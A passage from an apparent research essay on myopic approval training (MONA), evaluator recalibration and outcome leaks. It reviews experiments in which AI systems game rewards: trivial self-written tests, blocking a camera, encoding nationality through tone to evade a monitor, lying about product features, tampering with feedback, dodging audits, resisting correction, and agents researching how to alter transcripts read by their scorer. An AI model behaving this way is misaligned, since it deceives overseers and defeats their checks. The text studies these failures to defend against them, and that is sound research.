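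The drawback is that the system can't learn good methods whose success nobody can explain. Suppose the model occasionally recommends an unusual savings schedule. The reviewer scores it 0.55, but 80% of clients are satisfied and 80% are better off, and no one can work out why. If the firm rejects the correction, the model keeps giving plain advice and 20 more clients in every hundred lose out. A full refit would have scored the schedule 0.80, higher than even pressing advice.

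Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of drawback. For example, they think a system trained with MONA would have found it difficult or impossible to learn move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They also think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, and recommend better monitoring first.

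Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates the drawback. Lee Sedol took the move seriously when he saw it, and commentators found it unusual but not foolish. Some of the openings that Go programs discovered made sense to people only after about ten more moves, but a patient reviewer could play through those moves. Lindner likewise finds it far easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one. A reviewer can therefore endorse many things they would never have invented. Filan suggests measuring how far this goes by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes.

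A policy trained on learned approval can also lack skill simply because it had too little training. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) trained a policy on approval from a model that had learned from labelled outcomes. The policy behaved as intended 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath attributes the gap to the short training run, which had only 1,536 steps.

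The savings firm could check the bank statements of a few hundred clients who followed the unusual schedule. If they have more money, the reviewer could endorse the schedule even without knowing why it works. The reviewer would again be relying on what worked before, but this time the evidence would be bank statements, which flattery can't change.

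## What have experiments found when approval depends on outcomes?

So far the case for an outcome leak rests on an argument and invented savings figures, but experiments have tested parts of the scheme. In the most direct experiment, a policy trained only on approval learned a forbidden trick once the approval depended on what happened next. In others, information about outcomes greatly improved the evaluator's judgment. Whether a forbidden trick could lead to a good result explains much of the difference between these findings.

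### What MONA optimizes

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its immediate reward plus all the reward expected to follow. Farquhar and colleagues replace the second part with an overseer's opinion. In situation *s*, a MONA policy learns to choose the action *a* that maximizes

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the reward that the environment gives at once and *A* is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

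A theorem in the paper shows which variables such a policy has an incentive to control. In a diagram where arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly affects, the policy has a *control incentive* over a variable if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to a reward it trains on. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the state the action immediately produces and that action's own reward and approval. A MONA policy therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick that would raise its reward three steps later, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

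If the overseer waits for a later state and bases the approval on it, the diagram gains an arrow from that state to the approval, and the incentive to control the state returns. The savings firm's corrections don't add this arrow, because no answer's score depends on its own result. But the theorem doesn't cover which actions the approval will favour, so it can't rule out the leak that a full refit causes.

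Two further proofs show how MONA's performance depends on the approval. If approval equals the future reward an expert would collect, the MONA policy does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the highest future reward any policy could collect, MONA finds the policy with the highest total reward. Farquhar and colleagues offer the second proof as evidence that MONA can compete with ordinary training. When the reward is flawed, however, the policy with the highest total may be the one that exploits the flaw, so it is dangerous to base approval on a perfect forecast of that reward.

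### Self-written tests and a blocked camera

In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten test cases for a problem and then code to solve it. Another model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code depends mainly on the share of those tests it passes.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was exploiting this arrangement after about 500 training steps. Asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA policy received the same rewards at each step, but the reward for the code didn't reinforce the choice of tests. It scored lower than the ordinary policy on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training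 had something to improve, which makes the starting point rather artificial.

The second task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. It can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Ordinary training produced agents that did this, but MONA didn't.

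The researchers also varied how many future steps the training counted in the game. Counting more steps made the camera trick more common, while counting too few with noisy approval left the agent unable to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, an intermediate number of steps gave good performance without the trick. In another run, they started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour the training reinforces, and doesn't merely keep the agent from trying the trick.

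The researchers derived the approval in this game from a policy they had already computed to behave as intended. This tests myopic training cleanly, but a firm that had such a policy wouldn't need to train another.

### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

The loan task gives a model an incentive to use an applicant's nationality, which it should ignore. Each made-up applicant wants to borrow $5,000. The researchers labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. As a result, cash flow matches the rewarded answer 70% of the time and nationality matches it every time.

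The model first summarizes the relevant facts. It is supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor deducts up to 1 point if the summary refers to nationality. The model then sees only its own summary and accepts or rejects the application, earning 1 for the rewarded answer and −1 for the other. A policy that uses only cash flow can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a higher average shows that the summaries are conveying nationality.

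Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002. The model was conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary had a cheerful tone and mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary described the margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration.

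They then made this swap throughout the data while keeping the original labels. The ordinary policy's reward dropped sharply, which shows that nationality was causing its decisions. The MONA policy's reward had settled at about 0.4, the highest possible without using nationality, and changed little after the swap.

The monitor's penalty for openness didn't cause the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They suspect that it already tended to avoid the subject before this training. A developer therefore can't assume that removing a penalty will make a model reveal its methods.

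### The trick returns when a frozen model decides

In the main loan test, the approval for each summary came from the monitor, which had no information about the decision that followed. Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen model, whose parameters never changed, read each summary and make the loan decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. Training was still myopic, because only a summary's own approval reinforced it. But the policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the swap test confirmed that nationality was affecting the frozen model's decisions.

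A made-up example shows why. Suppose the frozen model accepts a borderline applicant half the time after a neutral summary, three quarters of the time after a warm one and a quarter of the time after a cold one. A neutral summary then earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, while a warm summary of a Welsh applicant earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, as does a cold summary of an English applicant. Because the frozen model already responds to tone, the policy can earn this without a prearranged code between the two models.

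Ordinary training seems to begin with the same trick. A frozen model given the ordinary policy's early summaries made decisions almost as well as the policy did. The gap widened later in training, apparently because the policy had become better at reading its own hints. MONA prevented both tricks when approval came from the monitor, but the trick that requires no coordination returned when approval came from the frozen model.

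This is the best direct evidence for an outcome leak, since only the source of approval changed while the task and the myopic training stayed the same. The setup differs somewhat from the savings firm's scheme because the frozen model finished the task for every summary, so each approval reflected that summary's own simulated result. A recalibrated reviewer would have only patterns from earlier cases.

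Whether the trick would still work after that change depends on what the reviewer reads. A reviewer who sees both the application and the summary could learn that warm summaries of Welsh applicants and cold summaries of English ones lead to rewarded decisions. If the reviewer sees only the summary, it can't reward the policy for matching tone to nationality, because it must give the same text the same score for either nationality.

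### Where the hybrid designs fall

The experiments and the savings firm's options fit into the six ways of producing approval described earlier as follows, with the safest first.

| How the overseer forms approval | Example |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally | Camera game, with approval from a well-behaved policy |
| Predicts how useful the action will be | Main programming and loan tests; the savings reviewer before any correction |
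| Relies on a stronger predictor | A savings reviewer who consults a consequence model |
| Finishes the task and sees the reward | Loan test with the frozen decision-maker |
| Has the AI system finish it in a simulator | A rater who watches a simulated result of the model's own plan |
| Waits for the AI system's real result | A rater who reads the client's report before scoring |

Constant shifts, fixed rater weights and most rubric revisions belong in the second row, because the reviewer still predicts usefulness and outcomes only adjust the prediction. By the equivalence argument, a fully retrained reviewer favours the same advice as the last row, although it resembles the third. Accuracy reports and acceptance tests do not change the approval. Repeated selection can still let outcomes influence the system, as in population-based training, which copies the best-performing of many models.

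The order is largely conjecture. Farquhar and colleagues tested the second and fourth rows on the loan task and left a fuller comparison to later work.

### Learned approval in the camera game

To study that question, Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with learned approval. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it was part of the camera trick. Approval was the first probability minus the second. In some versions, Heath calibrated the classifiers with an S-shaped curve or isotonic regression.

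The best run with learned approval was the one described earlier. It showed the intended behaviour in 11.9% of games, never used the camera trick, and failed in the rest. In data released with the original paper, exact approval produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of games, while ordinary reinforcement learning used the camera trick in 91.5%. Those runs took about a million training steps, but no learned-approval run took more than 3,072.

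The absence of cheating may reflect a lack of skill. The trick requires the policy to block the camera and push two boxes into the hole, and a policy that can barely push in one isn't likely to manage that. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A control would be to stop ordinary reinforcement learning after the same 1,536 steps as the best version with learned approval. If that policy doesn't use the trick either, the absence of cheating isn't evidence that learned approval prevents it.

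It would help to count only the games in which a box goes in. Ruling out a trick rate of one in ten among those games, with 95% confidence, takes 29 games without a trick, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05. If a box goes in during 11.9% of games, that means playing about 240. But the result would describe only a beginner, and the worry about leaks is about what a policy learns once it is good at the task.

The classifiers also had an easier task than the savings reviewer because their labels marked the camera trick as a trick. The approval then subtracted the trick's estimated probability. The firm's satisfaction reports, however, count successful pressure on a client as a success. To match the camera experiment, the firm would need a record of which clients the model had manipulated, and with that record it would have little reason to fear a refit.

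### When hindsight helps

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied advice more like the savings firm's and found that outcome information helped a great deal. In their shopping task, a chatbot advises a customer choosing among three products. The chatbot sees every feature and price, but the customer has to ask about the features. Other versions of the task involve restaurants and online courses.

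Ordinary training used a simulated customer's opinion right after the purchase decision. In the hindsight version, a language model first simulated what happened next, such as whether a television had the 8K resolution the customer needed. The simulated customer then compared the service in that chat with the service in another. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each task.

They measured the benefit to the customer separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable option was $800 scored 0.8.

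| Training of Llama 2 7B in the shopping task | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate opinion | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight simulated by a 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did if it was trained on immediate opinions, but admitted that no option met the requirement if it was trained on opinions given in hindsight. The weaker simulator worked nearly as well as the stronger one.

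A study with 200 people gave similar results. Each participant dealt with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B in a fictional shop, one trained on immediate opinions and the other trained with hindsight. Participants at first rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, the rating fell to 2.65 for the version trained on immediate opinions and was 3.71 for the version trained with hindsight. Regret rates were 64% for the first version and 23% for the second, and the average benefit was −0.16 and 0.43, respectively.

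Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simulator's independence. The chatbot can raise a customer's hopes about a television, but it can't change the simulated television. Even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to lie, provided its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot said. Satisfaction reports on savings advice don't meet this condition, because the advice may have changed how clients judge their results.

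A simulation also has to run long enough. The paper shows that ignoring everything after *N* steps can change the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min)/(1 − γ),

where γ sets how much later rewards count and *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the possible error is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, on a total that can't exceed 10. A savings plan that fails in its eleventh month could look excellent in a ten-month simulation.

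### The objection to hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues object that Liang and colleagues address a single-step form of reward hacking, telling customers what they want to hear. They think hindsight is dangerous when the hacking takes several steps, and they cite the frozen loan decision-maker as an example. They would keep outcomes out of the approval and use better oversight to counter single-step hacking.

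The two results are compatible. In the shop, the simulated outcome recorded what the designers cared about, and lying couldn't improve it. In the loan task, the reward was higher for decisions based on nationality, which the designers had forbidden. Showing the overseer more of the outcome therefore helps if the outcome measures what the designers want, but otherwise strengthens the bad incentive.

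The shopping result is also weaker evidence for using outcomes than it first appears. The customers who gave immediate opinions couldn't see the feature table, and a reviewer who could see it would have caught the false 8K claim before anyone bought a television. The experiment shows that informed judgment beats uninformed judgment, but looking up the facts may work as well as waiting for the outcome. Hindsight is harder to replace when nobody can look up the answer in advance, as with most advice about the future, but in those cases the simulator's outcomes are guesses too.

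### Training the evaluator again and again

Studying how repeated corrections behave takes more than a frozen decision-maker and a single batch of simulated purchases. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four full rounds of training. In each round, the policy, a small language model, wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for human judgment, chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a small evaluator on these choices and then trained the policy on the evaluator's scores.

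After one round, the large model's scores for the policy collapsed when training against the small evaluator moved the policy too far from its starting point. This is *over-optimization*, where the policy gets better at exploiting an evaluator instead of doing the task. Each further round brought the small evaluator closer to the large one and reduced over-optimization. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

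Results depended heavily on how each round trained the evaluator and the policy. Training the evaluator on all the data collected so far worked better than using only the latest batch or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't unlearn bad behavior, and with the large model their average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is a good reason for the savings firm to retrain its model from a clean version after correcting the reviewer.

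The main finding is encouraging only because the large model both supplied the labels and defined what counted as good. For the savings firm, the equivalent labels are satisfaction reports. A reviewer that matches those reports more closely each round will also grow more approving of advice that presses customers. The same convergence that repaired the small evaluator would let satisfaction reports leak into the reviewer's approval.

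In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) asked how little expert attention such updates need. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A much stronger Claude model played the expert and wrote detailed comments. The evaluator started as a copy of the model being trained and learned from those comments between stretches of training.

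They measured each method's improvement as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. Changing only the evaluator's instructions recovered up to about 35% of that improvement in both tasks, with 50 times fewer expert judgments for the stories and 30 times fewer for the plans. For Haiku, changing the instructions worked no better than leaving them alone. Retraining the evaluator on the comments recovered about 80% of the improvement for the stories with up to 20 times fewer judgments, and all of it for the plans with 10 times fewer. Each method had only one or two runs.

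An evaluator that learned only from the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit. The policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every round, even though the evaluator had learned from 20,000 initial scores and 10,000 more per round. This result is discouraging for the savings firm, because a yes-or-no satisfaction report contains even less information than a score out of 100. At 1,000 reports a year, the firm would also need twenty years to match the initial 20,000 scores. A reviewer might learn far more per case from interviews with clients about what went wrong.

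When Ye and Benton changed only the instructions, they had the expert judge 100 fresh answers after every 50 training steps. They stopped training when quality fell, because over-optimization was hard to reverse. A firm whose outcomes take a year to arrive can't use them to stop training in time. It could use a human expert for these frequent checks and use the client reports to check, less often, whether the expert is right.

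### Audits that pay, and audits that only veto

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used random audits during training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. A policy's reward was normally the score from a small reward model. With some probability, an audit replaced that score with the average score from two much better models and subtracted a penalty if the small model had overrated the answer by too much.

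Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones. A 20% chance of a penalty and a 2% chance of one ten times as large are equal on average, but the policy's win rate with independent judges was about 4 percentage points higher with the 20% chance. Rare severe audits barely beat no audits. Part of the gain may come from the better scores that audited answers receive, because the higher rate audits ten times as many answers.

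Random audits also did as well, per audit, as audits aimed at suspicious answers. When the rule for choosing which answers to audit was predictable, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, a first sign that policies learn to avoid audits. Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing the cases where their evaluator was least certain or most wrong. The savings firm needs random selection anyway for unbiased estimates, and it seems to lose little by using it.

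These audits reward the policy directly, so they don't test recalibration. A more relevant result comes from one small reward model that gave higher scores to confident invented details. Policies trained on it made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests. Neither reward model detected when an answer agreed with a user's mistake, but neither scored such answers higher, and this kind of flattery didn't increase. Wang and colleagues conclude that policies learn to do what the evaluator rewards, while faults it overlooks persist. If this holds for savings advice, a reviewer who overlooks pressure does less harm than one who has been refitted to reward it.

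Researchers can also use outcome records only to block the evaluator's mistakes. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this with robot arms in *Trusting Imagined Futures*. A reward model predicts from a generated video how well a proposed movement would go. A separate auditor, trained on cases where high predictions had preceded poor real movements, estimates the risk that the prediction is too high. A new movement replaces the existing training example only if its predicted advantage is large and the estimated risk is low.

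The resulting policies succeeded in 76.25% of simulated tasks, 3 percentage points more than policies trained on the existing examples. The auditor accounted for about 1.5 of those points. In recordings from real robots, the number of selected movements that finished cleanly rose from 35 to 42 out of 60. The gains are modest, and the reward model had itself learned from both good and bad outcomes.

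The veto, which lets outcomes lower a reviewer's score but never raise it, is still an interesting idea for the savings firm. It gives plain advice 0.60 and pressing advice 0.50, the same scores as when a person reviews the corrections, but nobody has to read the conversations. The veto fails if the reviewer already overlooks the pressure. Subtly pressing advice that scored 0.72 would keep its score while plain advice fell from 0.70 to 0.60, so its lead would grow from 0.02 to 0.12. The veto would also never raise the score of the unusual savings schedule that helped most of the clients who followed it.

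### The combination nobody seems to have tested

A brief search found no experiment that runs the whole loop, with delayed outcomes, random audits and several updates to an evaluator that is the policy's only source of reward, though one may exist. Each of the experiments above includes some of these parts.

| Experiment | Source of the feedback | Rounds of evaluator training | Can a forbidden trick earn good feedback? |
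|---|---|---|---|
| Loans with a frozen decision-maker | Reward for a simulated decision | None | Yes |
| Camera game with learned approval | Games labelled as intended or tricked | One | No, the labels identify the trick |
| Shopping with hindsight | Simulated purchases | One | No, if the simulator ignores the chat |
| Repeated reward-model training | A larger reward model | Four | Only by fooling the larger model |
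| Expert comments | A stronger language model | Several | Only by fooling the stronger model |
| Audits with fines | Two better reward models | One | Only by fooling the better models |
| Robot movements | Measured movements | One | Probably not |

The loan test is the only one in which a known forbidden trick reliably earns good feedback, and its decision-maker never changes. The multi-round experiments use feedback the researchers treat as correct. None of them shows how many corrections it takes for a reviewer who at first disapproves of a trick to start approving of it, or whether a constant shift or a monotone correction would prevent this.

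The loan task could answer both questions with fairly few resources. A reviewer would read and score each application and summary, and the policy would train only on that score. A frozen model would make the decisions. Researchers would reveal the rewards for a random 2% of these decisions, but only after the policy had trained for several more rounds. They would then correct the reviewer and repeat the process, with separate runs for a constant shift, a monotone correction and a full refit. They would detect the trick from an average decision reward above 0.4, followed by the nationality swap, even if every summary looked neutral.

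## Does the policy gain a reason to influence later corrections?

A full refit can teach the savings model to press clients even if the model only follows the current scores. A second leak would occur if the model gave advice that scores badly now because the results will improve its scores later. For example, the model presses a client, the client reports being satisfied, and the audit picks up the report. The firm then adjusts the reviewer to score such advice higher, and the model earns the higher score in the next round.

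Suppose there are two rounds with a full refit between them, and the refit changes scores only for the kinds of advice included in the audit. A model that gives only plain advice scores 0.70 per answer in the first round. The audit then lowers the score for plain advice to 0.60, so the model's total over both rounds is 1.30. If the model instead presses one client in ten in the first round, its average for that round falls to 0.68. But an audit of 1,000 answers then includes about 100 pressing ones, enough to raise their score from 0.50 to about 0.75. The model can then press every client in the second round, for a total of 1.43. Training that maximized this total would favour pressing a tenth of the clients in the first round.

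### Why training within a round ignores the next one

The firm can avoid this by fixing the reviewer before each round and reinforcing each answer only by its own score. In round *k*, training then moves the policy, on average, in the direction

E[*Aₖ*(*x*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *x*)],

where *Aₖ*(*x*, *a*) is the score that round's reviewer gives answer *a* in situation *x*. The next reviewer's scores don't appear in the formula. Pressing advice earns 0.50 in the first round against 0.70 for plain advice, so it becomes less common, whatever the audit does later. The higher score in the second round reinforces only that round's answers, and the earlier answers that produced the favourable reports get no credit. This agrees with MONA's theorem, since no path leads from an answer through the corrected reviewer to a reward that trains the answer.

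Developers who retrain reward models often already do so in rounds. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), each round has two policy updates and one reward-model update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that training the policy for longer between reward-model retrainings gave better final results on a summarization task.

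Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that removing an incentive for a behaviour is different from forbidding it. Even if a model pressures some clients only by accident, a full refit will still use the resulting records.

### How the signal comes back

The policy again has a reason to influence later corrections when training adds up rewards from before and after a change in the evaluator. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for people whose opinions an AI system can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Leaving him alone earns 10 points per step. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 points but turns Bob into a believer, and each one after that earns 100. Over two steps, leaving him alone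 earns 20 points and showing him conspiracy theories earns 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and the conspiracy theories earn 100.

Retraining on Bob's new opinions wouldn't necessarily undo the damage, because he would now ask for more conspiracy theories. Myopic training doesn't prevent all such influence either. Clickbait raises engagement immediately and erodes trust later, so a myopic system will choose it, while a system that counts later rewards may not.

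A savings firm is unlikely to add up scores over two years on purpose, but it could do so by accident if, for example, it tried several training settings and kept the one with the highest total score over a period in which the reviewer changed. Choosing settings this way adds an outer loop to training. Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of loop in a simple game where cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. They wanted the agent to ignore the later reward and defect. Agents trained only on immediate reward almost always defected. When an outer loop adjusted the agents to maximize their total reward over several steps, they often learned to cooperate.

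Giving later rewards zero weight does not guarantee myopic behaviour, even without an outer loop. The researchers trained an agent this way with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, with defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5.

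To fix this, the researchers rotated several agents through copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment benefited the next one. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple game but didn't work well in a simulation of news recommendation. The savings firm could try something similar by training several models and correcting each one's reviewer with records from another model's clients.

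*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) measures the influence of a single answer by calculating how training the reward model on that answer would change the answer's own score. Refitting a reviewer by squared error raises the score when the outcome record is higher than the score and lowers it when the record is lower. On average, then, refitting would raise the score of pressing advice and lower the score of plain advice.

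### Judging future plans by the present reward

An agent that plans ahead does not necessarily have a reason to make its evaluator more generous. Everitt and colleagues compare two such agents. The first maximizes the rewards it will actually receive, Σ *R*(*Sₜ*; Θ*ₜ*), where *Sₜ* is the situation at time *t* and Θ*ₜ* is the reward function in force then. The second, planning at time *k*, judges the whole future by its present reward function, so it maximizes Σ *R*(*Sₜ*; Θ*ₖ*). The second agent would value a plan to press clients next year at 0.50 per answer, even if next year's reviewer would give it 0.75.

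The agent's incentives also depend on whether it anticipates how a correction will change its later behaviour. If it does, it has a reason to protect its present reward function, because after the correction it would pursue something else. If it instead plans as if it will always follow its present function, it has no reason to prevent the correction or bring it about.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid game in which the agent should collect diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, but passing the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward settings itself.

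| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the rewards it will actually receive | Changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Uses the present reward and anticipates corrections | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses the present reward and ignores future corrections | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |

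The second agent would be a problem for the savings firm too, because it would have a reason to get client reports that match the current scores so that the audit finds nothing to correct.

The third agent is safe only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the firm showed clients the reviewer's scores, a change in the scores could change what clients do, and the agent might gain by influencing the scores.

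### Letting the present evaluator veto an update

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns this idea into a training method. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the system, one with that experience and one without it. The current evaluator, frozen for the comparison, scores both copies' behavior. The system learns from the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

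If the evaluator's estimate of a policy's true performance is never off by more than ε, an accepted experience can leave the trained copy at most 2ε worse than the other. The gap reaches 2ε only if the evaluator overrates the trained copy by ε and underrates the other by ε.

In one test, the agent should push a box upward but finds a button that gives it five extra points and leads it to push the box down. Under ordinary training, the agent pursued the button. Under the new method it did not, because an evaluator trained beforehand without the button gave a lower score to the copy of the agent that pressed it. Across four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

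The copies need enough training for their behaviour to diverge. Comparing the policy before and after a single training step didn't reliably work, because the evaluator had already begun to reward the trick by the time the behaviour changed. Much of the protection also came from the clean starting data. Even without a veto, training on a frozen reward model learned from those data matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, though it failed badly where that model contained errors.

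The method needs starting data free of reward hacking, and it allows any trick that the evaluator already scores highly. It also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

The savings firm could apply the same check to a proposed correction by training one copy of its model on the corrected reviewer's scores and another on the present reviewer's. If the correction were a full refit, the first copy would give pressing advice, which the present reviewer scores below plain advice, so the firm would reject the refit. But the firm would also reject a correction that raised the scores of the unusual savings schedule, because the present reviewer underrates that schedule.

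If the model already gives the advice that the present reviewer rates highest, no correction that changes its advice can raise the present score. The check would then block useful corrections along with harmful ones. It is better suited to a model that is still learning a task its evaluator can already judge well.

### Corrections that the policy can't steer

Another approach lets the agent plan for corrections but gives it no way to choose their direction. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a reward-learning process *uninfluenceable* if what it learns depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who could earn rewards more easily as a banker. If the parents agree, asking either one reveals their shared view, but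 if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask.

An agent can have a reason to influence its reward function even if it can't change the one it will end up with on average. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the average reward function is the same. But the agent will switch the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

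One way to make a process uninfluenceable is to use the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had been acting instead. The savings firm could approximate this by correcting the reviewer only with reports from clients of an older model that it no longer trains. The new model's advice would then not affect the corrections. But these corrections might not transfer to the kinds of advice the new model gives, and a full refit would still reward advice that presses clients if the older model sometimes gave it.

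An agent can also learn directly what the user wants, treating feedback as evidence. The designer must then specify how feedback relates to the user's real wishes. If the designer assumes that satisfaction always means benefit, the agent will mistake the satisfaction of clients it has flattered for evidence that it helped them. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may seek information in harmful ways, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

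### Asking about an action that the system didn't take

An action can also corrupt the feedback used to judge it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues address this by drawing two actions independently from the same policy. The system carries out one and asks the supervisor to evaluate the other, and training reinforces only the evaluated action.

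Suppose that carrying out an action adds an amount *c* to whatever feedback the supervisor gives next. If *q* is the action in question and *A*(*x*, *q*) is its true approval, the average update is

E[(*A*(*x*, *q*) + *c*) ∇ log π(*q* | *x*)] = E[*A*(*x*, *q*) ∇ log π(*q* | *x*)] + E[*c*] E[∇ log π(*q* | *x*)].

The terms separate because the two actions are independent. The last expectation is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without corruption.

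For example, suppose the reviewer's true approval is 0.70 for plain advice and 0.50 for pressing advice, but carrying out pressing advice adds 0.40 to the next rating, whichever kind of advice is being rated. Under ordinary approval training, pressing advice would be rated 0.90 and plain advice 0.70. With decoupling, and a policy that presses half the time, both ratings rise by 0.20 on average, so plain advice still rates higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.70 for pressing advice.

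The guarantee requires that the corruption affect all questions equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise the feedback specifically on themselves. If pressing advice adds 0.40 only to ratings of pressing advice, decoupling favours it once the policy gives such advice more than half the time. Below that share, plain advice still gets the higher average rating.

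The researchers tested decoupling in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the feedback in 78% of episodes. Approval without decoupling reduced this to 18% with one algorithm and 26% with another, and decoupling reduced it further, to 6% and 12%. Even an agent that couldn't reach its training feedback disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes. Penalizing ordinary reinforcement learning agents with a learned tampering detector didn't help, because they learned to evade it.

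These results are averages over two runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the results don't show how well decoupling works with a fallible supervisor. Decoupling also can't protect outcome records, because they exist only for advice that clients received.

### Audits that the policy can't predict

If the savings model could predict which of its 50,000 answers the firm would audit, it could put 100 pressing answers into the audit by pressing only those 100 clients. It would lose 0.20 points for each, or 20 points in total. If the firm audited 1,000 answers at random, the model would have to press about 5,000 clients to get 100 pressing answers into the audit. It would then lose about 1,000 points, 50 times as many, to have the same influence on the correction.

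Unpredictable audits may still not be enough, because they prevent the model from behaving differently only where someone will look but don't stop it from changing its behaviour everywhere. In the two-round example, pressing everyone after the correction gains 0.15 points per answer, or 7,500 points over 50,000 answers. Removing that reward depends on how the firm trains the model.

Random selection also fails if the model can recognize the chosen cases. For example, before the model advises them, the firm might ask some clients for permission to survey them, and the model might see their replies. The firm can avoid this by drawing the sample after the model gives its advice, as Christiano's random-labelling scheme does with its coin flip.

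If the model can edit the records, it doesn't need to influence any clients. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents tried to learn how an evaluation scored them and researched ways to alter the transcripts they thought the scorer would read. The list of audited cases therefore needs the same protection from the model as the outcome records.

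### Goals that a model already has

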